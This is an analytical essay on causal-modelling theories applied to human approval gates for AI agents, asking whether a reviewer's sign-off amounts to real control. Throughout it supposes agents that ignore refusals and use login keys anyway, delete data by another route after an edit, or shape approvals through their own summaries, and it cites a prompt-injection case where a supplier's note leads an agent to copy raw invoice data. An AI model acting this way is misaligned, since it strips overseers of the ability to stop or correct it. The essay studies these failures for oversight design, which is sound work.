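When the backup is the agent's own readiness to use a login key after a refusal, the right way to model it depends on the purpose. A security team investigating the deletion has reason to treat the readiness as a variable, because the company could have revoked the key or chosen another agent, and the team would want to know what difference that would have made. But when we test the control of the administrator who receives the request, the readiness belongs in the background, because the administrator cannot change how the agent will react to the answer. If we supposed that the agent had no such readiness, we would assume away what puts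 the administrator's control in doubt. With the readiness in the background, the approval is not a cause under the 2026 definition.

By the same reasoning, the nightly job is background for an administrator who cannot cancel it, so their approval would not be a cause either. This conflicts with the usual judgement about preemption, which counts the approval as a cause. I think the conflict is tolerable, because people who make that judgement are usually asking how the database came to be deleted, not what the administrator could have done about it. Halpern and Pearl accept that the choice between background and variable depends partly on what the model is for.

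### What counts as normal

Adding a ranking of normality gives the modeller another choice, which can change the verdict even when the equations stay the same. In the detailed model, the 2005 test of the approval relies on a situation in which nobody approved and nobody scheduled a job. With the ranking, that situation counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. At a company that runs a clean-up job on every server, a server without one is unusual, so the approval may not count as a cause. If company policy forbids such jobs on customer data, the situation without a job is more normal, and the approval counts as a cause.

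*Actual causation and the art of modeling* lists several kinds of norm that affect people's causal judgements: what usually happens, what morality requires, what an institution's policies allow, and how a part is supposed to work. It cites an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a department allows administrative assistants, but forbids professors, to take pens from the office. An assistant and a professor each take one. People were more inclined to call the professor's act a cause of the resulting problem.

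These norms conflict for an agent that regularly ignores refusals, because its usual behaviour is forbidden. Halpern and Hitchcock do not say which norm should win. They warn that a modeller can make any causal claim false in the model by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every situation that would support the claim. As a partial remedy, they suggest taking norms from public sources. For example, a seat belt that falls below the legal standard can count as a cause of a death, while one that meets the standard but breaks under extreme force does not. A written policy on what an agent must do after a refusal could supply a public norm for a gate.

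### Can more detail settle it?

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proved that under the 2005 definition, adding detail to a model need not lead to a final answer. The proof considers conservative extensions, which add variables to a model while preserving every relation among the existing variables.

Suppose an administrator approves something unrelated to the deletion of a database. Add a variable X for some condition that was normal at the time, and let the deletion fail only if X had been abnormal and the approval had been missing. This is consistent with the original model, because X was never abnormal. Under the 2005 definition, however, we can suppose that X was abnormal. The deletion then depends on the approval, so the approval counts as a cause. Adding another variable can cancel the effect of X, so that the approval no longer counts as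 a cause. Halpern shows that the answer can alternate forever as more variables are added.

Halpern calls the result disconcerting but doubts that it matters in practice, since a new variable that made a difference would probably have attracted attention already. There is also a formal safeguard, which is that adding variables cannot turn a single event into a cause if it is always abnormal for those variables to depart from their equations. Halpern admits that this condition is a strong assumption. It amounts to treating what actually happened with each added variable as normal. For a backup, that means treating its readiness as normal, which may be what the two sides dispute.

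The construction fails under the plain 2015 definition, which never gives X a value that X did not have. Under that definition, a single event that is a cause in one model remains a cause in every conservative extension, because the test that revealed it still gives the same result. But an event that is not a cause can become one, as the approval does when G and T are added to the fixed-backup model. A vendor that wants the approval to count as a cause can therefore add variables without risking that verdict, while a critic who wants the opposite verdict has to remove some.

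Lee and Bareinboim prove that Halpern's alternation cannot occur under their definition, but the change described above still can. Adding B as a variable to a model that had held B fixed preserves every relation among H, G, T and E, yet it makes the approval a cause when it was not one before. The theorem does not rule this out because it applies only where a refusal would itself have met the dependence condition, and here it would not.

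### Rules for choosing a model

Philosophers call a model apt if it is suitable for drawing conclusions about causes. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, collects three rules that everyone in this literature accepts:

- *Exclusivity:* the values of one variable must rule each other out.
- *Exhaustivity:* together, they must cover all the possibilities.
- *Distinctness:* different variables must stand for events that could occur independently.

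These rules exclude some bad models of a gate. Suppose a log has a single field that records what released the command as either "administrator" or "timer". A model built on that field cannot represent a command that was never released, so the database is lost whichever value the field takes, and the approval is never a cause. The field therefore breaks exhaustivity, and if the administrator and the timer could both release the same command, it breaks exclusivity too.

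But the rules depend on what one treats as possible. McDonald shows this with the train that reaches the station by either of two tracks. If there can be only one train, a train on the left track rules out one on the right, so the tracks cannot have separate variables, and flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. If there could have been a second train, the tracks can have separate variables, and the flip was a cause. At a gate, an analyst who assumes that the agent will always succeed by exactly one route has a reason to combine G and T into one variable. An analyst who thinks that someone could have blocked both routes has a reason to separate them. McDonald calls such a set of background possibilities a modal profile and leaves open whether there is a correct one.

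Some philosophers add that a model should include only serious possibilities. The late Queen's failure to water someone's plants would then not count as a cause of the plants' death. This requirement also raises the question of whether an agent not disposed to bypass refusals is a serious possibility, and who decides.

McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* (2025) proposes a further rule, called Evident Mediation. It requires a model to include any partially mediating variable, roughly one that carries some but not all of one variable's influence on another. The rule is meant to separate cases that share an equation but differ in their causes. In one such case, two rocks hit a window together and it breaks. In another with the same equation, an assassin holds back poison from a king whose bodyguard has already added an antidote, and the king survives. Most people count each rock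 as a cause of the window breaking, but don't count the antidote as a cause of the king's survival.

Those who rely on normality say that poisoning is abnormal. McDonald objects that they have not said which norms apply or how to weigh them, and that causation would depend on human conventions if office rules about pens helped determine it. Evident Mediation does not depend on norms. It would presumably require a model of our approval to include T, which carries part of the effect of refusing, and so would rule out the coarse model. But it does not seem to settle how to treat B, because the job's readiness does not lie between the approval and the deletion.

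Another approach is to build stability into the theory of causation. Gallow's *A model-invariant theory of causation* (2021) offers a theory whose verdicts do not change when one removes an inessential variable. On this view, a cause passes on deviant behaviour (behaviour that departs from a default state) to its effect. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, treat this theory as the strongest competitor to their own but argue that theirs fits causal judgements better. Applying Gallow's theory to an approval gate is difficult because someone must still decide what counts as deviant. An agent that stops after a refusal may be in its default state according to the vendor's manual but in a deviant one according to its record.

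### When an interested party picks the model

Suppose a customer sues the vendor of the agent that deleted the database, and the agent would have ignored a refusal. The vendor can present the detailed model with B as a variable. In that model, the administrator's approval was a cause of the deletion under both the 2015 and 2026 definitions, and the agent's readiness to bypass the gate was not. The customer can instead treat that readiness as a fixed feature of the product and use the 2026 definition. The approval was then not a cause, and the gate did nothing to protect the data.

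An auditor can also reach a favourable result by choosing which outcome to model. "The administrator's approval caused the logged deletion" may be true of every entry in the log, because each entry describes a deletion that went through the approval gate. A reader could easily mistake this for the claim that the approvals decided which databases survived. As Halpern and Hitchcock say of lawyers, anyone who relies on a causal model should have to justify it, and the other side needs to know which objections to it are fair.

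### Reading the model off the software

One reply is that software leaves less room for choice of model than stories about assassins. *Causality & Control Flow* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2019) proposes giving a program's control flow (which branches it takes and in what order) its own variables. Under the paper's definition, a set of events is a cause if it is enough for the outcome whatever the other inputs are, as long as the program takes no branch that it did not actually take, and if no smaller set would be enough.

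In the approval case, this means keeping the backup branch off. The approval alone is then enough for the deletion, while the backup's readiness is not, so only the approval is a cause. Künnemann and colleagues tested the definition on 34 examples, mostly from the literature on causation, and found that it agreed with the philosophers they cite. In a case where a trainee assassin has a supervisor in reserve, both are causes under the definition if the model has no variables for control flow, but only the trainee is if the model includes them.

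The verdict can depend on the harness's code even when the table of inputs and outputs is the same. One harness might run a delete command when someone releases it, and another might run the command unless someone blocks it. In both, the database is lost exactly when there is an approval or a ready backup. In the first harness, the approval is a cause, as we have just seen. In the second, the only branch that could save the database is the block, which did not run. Under the definition, the block therefore stays off, so the database is lost whatever the administrator answers, and the approval is not a cause. An auditor can find out which harness a company has by reading its code.

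This is useful for timers, queues and second reviewers, but less so for the agent, because the harness code does not specify what a language model will do after a refusal. Künnemann and colleagues assume that a program's data determine which branch it takes, and they do not claim that their modelling principles apply everywhere. Their definition also counts the railway switch as a cause when each track has its own branch variable. The same reasoning makes the approval a cause in the rerouting case, so the method cannot distinguish a backup from an agent that reacts to being refused.

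A log of past actions has a similar limit. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) looks for causes directly in a recorded history. The method removes the history's opening actions, discards any later ones that have become impossible, and checks whether the outcome still occurs. This avoids building a model by hand for each case, but the history doesn't include a backup that never ran or show how the agent would have responded to a refusal that nobody gave.

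### Requiring agreement, or stating the model

Another reply is to accept a causal claim only if it holds in every apt model. Under the 2015 definition, the approval passes this test if apt models must include T as a separate variable, because it is then a cause whether B is a variable or fixed. But it would also pass if the agent ignored every refusal, so passing tells us little about control. Under the 2026 definition, whether the approval is a cause depends on whether the model fixes B, so the claim fails.

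All four models do imply that the database would have been lost after a refusal. They have to, because each must correctly predict the effect of an intervention on H. Once people agree on what counts as a refusal and what counts as losing the database, the answer does not depend on whether anyone includes G, T or B, or on what they consider normal. This is a considerable advantage over any of the verdicts about actual causation when judging control.

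The remaining reply is to accept that the verdicts are relative. McDonald argues in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* that any analysis based on causal models makes causation a relation between a cause, an effect and a third thing. An auditor who accepts this would write that the approval was not a cause of the database's loss, relative to a model that holds the agent's response to refusal fixed and defines the outcome as whether the data exists the next morning. The vendor's opposite claim could also be true relative to the vendor's own model. This may disappoint a court that wants to know who caused the loss, but it shows both sides exactly where they disagree. This approach works best if the company and the vendor agree on the outcome, the background and the relevant norms when they install the gate, before either knows which model would favour it.

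## Is a sign-off that was never going to be refused a form of control?

When a backup is ready to carry out the deletion, or the agent works around refusals, the administrator cannot save the database, however carefully they read the request. In the rubber-stamp case, the administrator could save it by refusing, because no backup exists, the agent obeys refusals, and the deletion cannot run without the click. But they read nothing and would have approved any request.

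Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision. Someone who gives a mandatory sign-off meets this definition, "however routine" the sign-off is. But they deny that clicking "approve" without genuine judgement makes someone an overseer. They say an overseer also needs preparation and the ability to monitor the system consciously and step in. The click and the judgement therefore need separate variables.

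### The click and the judgement

Let H and E stand for the approval and the action, as before, and treat the agent's request as background. Two new variables describe what comes before the click:

- C: the proposal is safe (1) or harmful (0)
- J: the administrator judges it acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0)

For a careful administrator, the equations are:

J = C

H = J

E = H

For the rubber-stamping administrator, the middle equation becomes H = 1. They may still have an opinion about the request, but it doesn't affect their answer. Suppose the proposal is safe, so every variable is 1 in both models.

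| Setting | E, careful administrator | E, rubber-stamping administrator |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 |
| do(H=0) | 0 | 0 |
| do(J=0) | 0 | 1 |
| do(C=0) | 0 | 1 |

Both approvals pass the but-for test, so by Halpern's result they are causes under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

In the second model, by contrast, the judgement is neither a cause of the action nor part of one under any version. It could affect the action only through the approval, and the equation for H no longer includes J, so no values of the other variables make the action depend on J. The judgement causes nothing in this model. The content of the proposal causes the administrator's opinion but not the approval or the action.

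The but-for test misses this because it shows what the gate would do with a refusal, but not how likely a refusal is. Ranking situations by how normal they are does not help either, because a refusal is abnormal both from someone who approves everything and from a careful administrator reviewing a plainly safe request.

### Approvals drawn at random

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (April 2026) simulated a robot arm on a mobile base, with software that checked each action the agent proposed. In one test, the robot shared its space with people, and riskier actions needed human approval. No human took part in the test, and the program drew the approvals at random, so they involved no judgement.

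The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. When the researchers removed it, all such requests went ahead. In a separate test, the system intercepted 97.2% of unauthorised actions with the gate and 79.3% without it.

So each approval was necessary, although none depended on the request it released. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the gate and not the quality of human judgement, which they leave to a future study with real users. They still cite the perfect blocking rate when they match their framework to the European Union's requirement of effective human oversight. The result supports only part of that requirement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the power to intervene from awareness of what the system is doing and of the risks, and random approvals involve no awareness.

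### Three reviewers

An invented example shows what is missing. An agent makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them harmful, and none can run without a click. Three reviewers each go through the whole set:

- Reviewer A approves everything.
- Reviewer B refuses 9 harmful proposals and 20 safe ones.
- Reviewer C refuses 29 proposals at random, which catches 0.29 harmful ones on average.

| | A | B | C, on average |
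|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of refusal, per proposal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proposals refused | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Share of harmful proposals refused | 0% | 90% | 2.9% |
| Share of safe proposals refused | 0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Sensitivity of sign-off | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Harmful actions carried out | 10 | 1 | 9.71 |
| Correct answers | 99.0% | 97.9% | 96.2% |

Every click is equally necessary, but only B's decisions depend on what the agent proposes. The sensitivity of sign-off is how much the decision to approve or refuse depends on what is proposed. If proposals are either harmful or safe, we can measure sensitivity as the probability of refusing a harmful one minus the probability of refusing a safe one. If there are more kinds of proposal, we can measure the dependence in bits.

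Strictly, sensitivity is about what the reviewer would have done if this proposal had been harmful and nothing else had changed. The observed rates are a good guide to that only if harmful and safe proposals are otherwise alike. If all the harmful ones came from an unfamiliar account, B might have been reacting to the account rather than to the harm.

The refusal rate does not measure sensitivity. B and C both refuse 2.9% of proposals but have very different sensitivity, while A and C have different refusal rates and the same sensitivity. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight. The share of correct answers does not measure sensitivity either. A has the highest score because harmful proposals are rare.

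Refusals can also rise without any gain in detection. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. They varied only the assistant's account of how it had reached its recommendation and the labels on the evidence. The models caught close to 100% of the bad recommendations throughout. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most easily affected model went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%, so its refusals became a worse guide to which recommendations were bad.

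Chen and colleagues use signal detection theory, which has separate measures for how well an observer can distinguish two kinds of item and for the threshold at which the observer responds. The ability to distinguish them, d′, equals z(share of harmful proposals refused) − z(share of safe proposals refused), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For B, d′ is about 3.3. For C it is 0, which means no ability to distinguish signal from noise (*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, 2023). For A it is undefined, because someone who never refuses might be unable to recognise harm or might recognise it perfectly and approve anyway. The sensitivity of sign-off is 0 in both cases, because it measures the decision and not the ability behind it.

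### Why someone might approve everything

A person's approval may not depend on the content of the proposed action, either because the content doesn't affect their judgement or because their judgement doesn't affect whether they click "approve". Which of these happens, and why, affects how much control the person has left.

Someone who approves requests from habit may form no judgement at all. Some users go further and turn on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that this played a part in 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. A person who approves from habit can still refuse, and a startling request may make them stop and read. If it would, they have some control but seldom use it. Nothing in a request could have prompted the administrator in the rubber-stamp case to refuse.

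A reviewer may not have time to assess each proposal. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a reviewer who receives about 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent, which leaves roughly a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity.

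More requests for approval can mean less protection. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and less reliable with each one after that. When an automatic filter sent the reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. This pattern follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. If the curve is roughly right, whoever sets the workload has more control over what gets through than the reviewer does.

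A reviewer can read a whole request and still be unable to tell whether it is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send the file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

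Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied what the approval screen showed. The table also includes sensitivity, calculated from their figures.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Safe requests approved | Sensitivity of sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description only | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.37 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.47 |
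| Details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.55 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.62 |

The study was exploratory, and the gap between the last two screens could be due to chance. The gain from the first screen to the last was large, even though the click was equally necessary on all four. Approvals of safe requests also fell, though by much less, so some of the fall in harmful approvals may reflect greater caution.

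Missing information limits what a person controls. The user in the invoice example decides whether a file goes to the auditor, and their judgement is a cause of the result. But they do not control whether raw invoice data leaves the company, because they do not know they are deciding that.

A person with no acceptable alternative to approving may see the harm and approve anyway, so their approval doesn't follow their judgement. Darapaneni and colleagues ask whether an override was "available in fact", and say that overriding should not damage the person's career. If an administrator would lose their job for slowing the agent down, the refuse button works, but the employer has largely settled the answer. The administrator still has some control, because people sometimes accept such consequences, and this administrator might refuse a sufficiently terrible request.

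An alternative can be unattractive even when no one is applying pressure. In the rerouting case, an administrator who approves every deletion to keep the data off the temporary disk gives the same answer for each database, but bases it on a judgement about the two routes.

The agent often writes the description that its approver reads. Baum and Laux note that two people in the same causal position can differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or rely on it. If the agent's summary is the administrator's only source, their answers can vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the facts. They might refuse clumsily worded requests and approve well-written ones. Their refusal rate would look respectable, but they would not stop a well-written harmful request. The agent would then have more control over the approvals than the administrator would.

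Seeing the original evidence can limit this effect. Some of the accounts in Chen and colleagues' experiment contained a false claim to have verified the criterion that the recommendation failed. The models could see the contrary evidence and still caught nearly every error. People may be easier to persuade than these models, and neither could be expected to catch an error that the agent had concealed.

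### When the agent has earned it

Someone who approves every request may have a good reason. Even if the agent has worked well for two years, reading each request still takes time and may lead to mistaken refusals. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that people oversee systems meant to make better decisions than human experts do.

In the invented example, reviewer B prevents 9 harmful actions and wrongly blocks 20 safe ones. Leaving aside B's time, these refusals are worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than about 2.2 times as much damage as a wrong refusal. If only one proposal in 1,000 were harmful and B's error rates stayed the same, the threshold would be about 22 times. A's policy of blanket approval could therefore be better for a reliable agent whose mistakes are easy to undo.

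*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) takes the stricter view that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This inference is safe when the machine has made many errors. A reviewer who catches each harmful proposal with an independent probability of 0.9 would miss ten out of ten only once in ten billion times. But they would miss a single harmful proposal one time in ten, and if the agent had proposed nothing harmful, even a perfect reviewer might have approved everything. Baum and Laux describe a supervisor who watches an automated process and deliberately leaves it alone, which does not change the actual output, but who would have stopped a defective one.

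An unbroken run of approvals therefore doesn't show whether an administrator who trusts the agent still reads its requests. They can catch the first bad request only if they do, however well the agent has earned their trust. An administrator who has stopped reading may have been right to rely on the agent, but they made that decision long ago, and each new approval adds no judgement to it.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose classifying such arrangements by what people do, not by how the software is set up. In their draft scheme, a person counts as approving every material action only if the logs show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier. This fits earned trust well, since a good record is a reason to give an agent more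 autonomy. But rejections alone would be weak evidence of review, because Reviewer C rejects as many proposals as Reviewer B.

An administrator can change the decision to trust an agent in response to evidence. One who would take away the agent's delete permission after a bad deletion has some control over what the agent may do in future, but that control comes too late to save the database already deleted.

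## Is causal influence a better test than counterfactual dependence?

Some approval gates let a reviewer change a proposal as well as accept or reject it. Suppose a second administrator can also tell the agent to keep last year's invoices, wait until Friday or make a copy first. This administrator seems to have more control over the deletion than one who can only approve or refuse. The but-for test doesn't distinguish between them, because either could have saved the database by refusing. David Lewis's last theory of causation can.

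### Small changes to the cause

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis starts from the difficulty of saying when two events are the same. If the agent had deleted the database five minutes later, would that have been the same deletion, slightly delayed, or a different one? Lewis thinks people have never settled such questions and that a theory of causation should not depend on the answers. He therefore uses the term *alterations* for fully detailed variations on an event, including the one that actually occurred.

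One event, C, influences another, E, if a substantial range of alterations of C, none too distant from what happened, would have led to a range of alterations of E, at least some of them different from each other. So whether, when and how E occurs depends on whether, when and how C occurs. Lewis compares this to exploring an unfamiliar machine by wiggling one part at a time and watching what else moves.

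The administrator who can only approve or refuse influences the deletion. Refusing would have prevented it, and approving it five minutes later would have delayed it by five minutes. Lewis counts even the simplest pattern, with only two different results, as influence. He also holds that influence comes in degrees, which depend on how many alterations of the cause there are, how far they depart from what happened, and how much the resulting effects differ, though he gives no formula for combining these. The administrator who can edit has more influence, because there are more ways to alter the decision and they lead to more varied results.

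### Backups and detours

When the nightly job is the backup cause, influence distinguishes the approval from the job. If the administrator had approved at one o'clock instead of noon, the agent would have deleted the database at one. If the job had been due at ten past two instead of two, nothing would have changed, because the database was already gone. The approval is therefore a cause and the job is not. Lewis treats the major and the sergeant the same way, because a different order from the major would have changed what the soldiers did.

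A larger change to the job would have mattered, since a job scheduled for eleven in the morning would have deleted the database first. The verdict therefore depends on treating that change as too distant to count, and Lewis leaves the limit vague. Jovanović, in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, suggests a way to set it. The real cause is more delicately connected to the effect than the backup is, so some small changes to the real cause would alter the effect, while equally small changes to the backup would not.

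Other backups leave the real cause with no influence on the effect. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She monitors his brain and will take control if he is going to do otherwise. Jones behaves as she wants without her stepping in. Changing his initial brain state would not have changed the behaviour, because the neuroscientist would have stepped in. Lewis can still call that state a cause, because he defines causation as a chain of influence. The initial state influences the situation just after the neuroscientist has decided not to step in. That situation influences the behaviour, because by then it is too late for her to change her mind.

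Likewise, suppose a hidden process checks the administrator's answer at noon and would change a refusal to an approval. An administrator who approves is a cause of the deletion, through a chain of two steps, but has no influence on whether, when or how it happens. For control, this lack of influence seems to matter more than the unbroken chain.

Lewis's theory traces causation through chains of influence, so it also counts detours as causes. He discusses a case from Michael McDermott in which a man's friend and enemy each control a switch, and the man gets an electric shock if both switches are in the same position. The friend sees that the enemy's switch is on the left and moves his own to the right. The enemy then moves his to the right as well, and the man gets the shock. Lewis admits to some ambivalence but concludes that the friend's move was a cause of the shock, since it led to the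 enemy's move, which led to the shock. He argues that historians reason this way when they trace chains of events, in which actions often backfire. By the same reasoning, an administrator whose refusal sends the agent to the temporary disk is a cause of the loss of the database. The theory therefore doesn't distinguish between a backup and a switch in the usual way.

### The button and the switchboard

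Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. In one example, Pam is in a locked room with a single button, Bob is in another with a vast switchboard, and Vic is strapped to a chair and covered in electrodes. Pam presses her button, Bob just watches, and the current kills Vic.

Pam clearly caused the death, but her influence on it is slight. Vic dies in the same way whichever finger she uses and however hard she presses. Schaffer then reduces her influence further by supposing that Bob will act if Pam is even a millisecond late, and that her button started working only at the moment she pressed it. Pam can now change the time of death by only a millisecond. In a version with magic spells, which take effect at midnight no matter when someone casts them, she cannot change the time at all.

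Bob did nothing, but if he had acted differently, he could have changed the strength of the current, its timing or its path through Vic's body. If influence were causation, Bob's watching would be more of a cause than Pam's pressing. Schaffer thinks the theory leaves out the physical process that connects Pam's hand, but not Bob's, to Vic. This is close to what Hall calls production.

*In defence of influence?* (Noordhof 2001) answers both halves of the argument. Pam's pressing influences what Bob sees, and so whether he acts, which gives a chain of influence from Pam to Vic's death. In versions where Bob acts regardless, a difference of a millisecond still counts, because Lewis never required the difference in the effect to be large. As for Bob, operating a switchboard is not a variation on watching, as watching with one eye would be. If Bob is a backup, Noordhof finds it less strange to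 call him a cause, because he could have stopped Pam's signal.

But Noordhof then repairs the example by supposing that Bob's switches work only if Pam presses at some other time or not at all. Once she presses at the actual moment, he can do nothing. If Bob had been watching a moment earlier, or in front of a working switch, he could have changed what happened to Vic. These look like small alterations of his watching, so his watching counts as a cause, although nothing he could have done at the time would have made a difference. Lewis could exclude these alterations as too distant, but he would then need a reason to allow similar alterations of Pam's pressing.

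Jovanović agrees that a chain of influence answers Schaffer's objection about Pam, but thinks another example is a stronger objection. Suzy throws an ordinary rock at a bottle. Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors, a computer and an engine. If Suzy's throw went even slightly differently, the Smart Rock would intervene and make the bottle shatter exactly as it actually did. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle without any correction. Unlike Frankfurt's neuroscientist, the Smart Rock never stops monitoring and can intervene at any time until the bottle shatters. Lewis's analysis therefore has no intermediate event from which to build a chain, and it implies that Suzy's throw is not a cause, although it plainly broke the bottle. A real device would need time to react, but Jovanović replies that an analysis of the concept of causation should also hold under other laws of physics.

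An AI agent could behave rather like the Smart Rock. If the administrator edits a deletion request to spare two tables, the agent deletes them by another route, and the result is the same as it would have been without the edit. It would be odd to say the administrator had control because their click caused the approved part of the deletion. Schaffer's case gives a similar result. An engineer who watches a deletion from a console that can pause or redirect it did not cause the deletion, but may well have more control over it than the administrator who clicked "approve". The objections are therefore serious for a theory of causation, but much less so for using influence to measure control.

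### A chain is as strong as its weaker link

If influence measures control, its degrees matter, and they raise further problems. *Strevens's Counterexample to Lewis's "Causation as Influence", and Degrees of Causation* (Goh, 2020) discusses Michael Strevens's case in which Sylvie and Bruno fire identical lead balls at a jar. Bruno aims straight at it, while Sylvie plans to hit it after two ricochets. The balls collide in mid-air and swap paths, and Sylvie's ball breaks the jar. If she had fired a moment earlier or slightly to one side, the balls would have missed each other and Bruno's would have broken the jar at the same time and in the same way. Strevens concludes that Sylvie's shot is not a cause on Lewis's theory.

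Sungho Choi replied that a chain of influence does exist, because changing the mass or shape of Sylvie's ball just before the collision would have changed how the jar shattered. Goh accepts this for the sake of argument but objects that the theory still makes Sylvie's shot much less of a cause than Bruno's, while most people would consider it at least as much of a cause.

To show this, Goh has to say how much influence passes along a chain. One of the examples is almost an approval gate. A recruit can press a button to light a lamp, which signals a gunman to shoot a prisoner. If the recruit hasn't pressed the button by a certain time, a colonel will shoot the prisoner at the moment the gunman would have. The recruit presses the button and the gunman shoots.

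Giving the gunman a choice of rifles that kill in different ways makes the gunman's shot more influential but does not seem to make the recruit more of a cause. Giving the recruit a second button that stops the gunman does make the recruit more of a cause. Goh infers that the weaker link in a two-step chain determines how much of a cause the first event is. But the second button would not save the prisoner, because the colonel would still shoot, so someone can become more of a cause of a death without gaining any power to prevent it.

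### Switches and dials

Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, connects Lewis's notion of influence with what Woodward calls specificity. In the usual illustration, a radio's on/off switch determines whether there is any sound, while its tuning dial determines which of many programmes one hears. Both cause what comes out of the loudspeaker, but the dial is the more specific cause. An administrator who can only approve or refuse is like the switch, and one who can edit is more like the dial. Woodward distinguishes specificity from stability, which is whether a causal relationship survives changes in background conditions. A refusal that works only when nobody has set a timer is unstable, however many options the reviewer has.

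The philosopher of biology Paul Griffiths and colleagues quantified specificity in 2015. Their measure uses mutual information, which is how much knowing the setting of the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. The cause must vary through intervention, so mere correlation does not count.

If each setting is equally likely, a switch that always works gives 1 bit and a dial with eight stations gives 3. The same calculation for an approval gate gives:

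| What the reviewer can do | How the agent responds | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse | Obeys | 1 |
| Approve or refuse | Ignores 30% of refusals | 0.49 |
| Approve or refuse | Ignores every refusal | 0 |
| Approve, refuse, postpone or narrow | Obeys | 2 |

This fits ordinary judgements about control better than the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, under which an approval is a cause in all four rows if the agent's detour has its own variable. But bits don't measure importance. An administrator who could choose among eight ways to delete the database but could not refuse to delete it would have 3 bits of influence but no way to save it. The measure is useful only after someone has decided which differences in the outcome matter.

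Bourrat argues in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* that "specificity" covers at least two concepts and that information measures have mostly captured only one of them. The other is how close a relationship comes to pairing each cause with one effect and each effect with one cause. Variation of information measures this by adding the uncertainty about the effect, given the cause, to the uncertainty about the cause, given the effect, so a perfect match scores 0. A yes-or-no gate with an obedient agent scores 0, which is as good as a control with many settings can score. A gate with twenty editing options scores worse if the agent does the same thing in response to most of them, because nobody could tell from the result which option the reviewer chose.

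### Information from content to decision

So far we have treated the click as the cause and the action as the effect, but mutual information can also describe the step before the click, from the agent's proposal to the reviewer's decision. Reviewer A approves everything, so knowing the proposal doesn't help us predict the decision, and the mutual information is 0 bits. It is also 0 for Reviewer C, who refuses at random.

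Reviewer B refuses 29 of 1,000 proposals, or 2.9%. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no variable with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so the uncertainty about B's answer is 0.189 bits. Knowing whether a proposal is harmful reduces this to 0.146 bits on average, a difference of about 0.04 bits.

B catches nine harmful proposals in ten but scores low on mutual information because only 1% of the proposals are harmful, which leaves little to find out. Even a perfect reviewer would score only 0.08 bits. If half the proposals were harmful and B made errors at the same rates, B would score 0.69 bits. Comparisons between reviewers therefore need the same mix of proposals. Mutual information also ignores direction. A reviewer who approved all 10 harmful proposals and refused all 990 safe ones would score the same 0.08 bits as a perfect one. The sensitivity of sign-off would reveal the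 problem, because it would be −1 for this reviewer, compared with 0.88 for B.

The two steps form a chain from content to decision to action. If the action depends on the content only through the decision, then by the data-processing inequality, no more information can pass from content to action than passes through either step. This resembles Goh's conclusion about the weaker link. 0 bits pass from content to action if the reviewer reads nothing, even when the agent obeys, or if the agent ignores every refusal, even when the reviewer reads everything.

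### The person's share of the outcome

Often a machine judges the proposal before the person sees it. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a measure of the person's share of responsibility in such cases. It is the uncertainty about the final outcome that remains once everything the automation contributed is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. The share is 0 if the outcome always follows the machine, and 1 if knowing the machine's contribution does not reduce the uncertainty at all.

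Suppose an automatic filter recommends approval for half the requests and refusal for the other half, and a reviewer has the final say. If the reviewer departs from the recommendation one time in ten, equally often in each direction, the reviewer's share is 0.47. If it is one time in a hundred, the share is 0.08. Douer and Meyer found that a person's share is often low even when the system assigns them major functions. In two laboratory experiments, they had people classify items with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predicted shares correlated strongly with the measured ones. The main exception was that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a system much better than they were, and so took a larger share than they should have.

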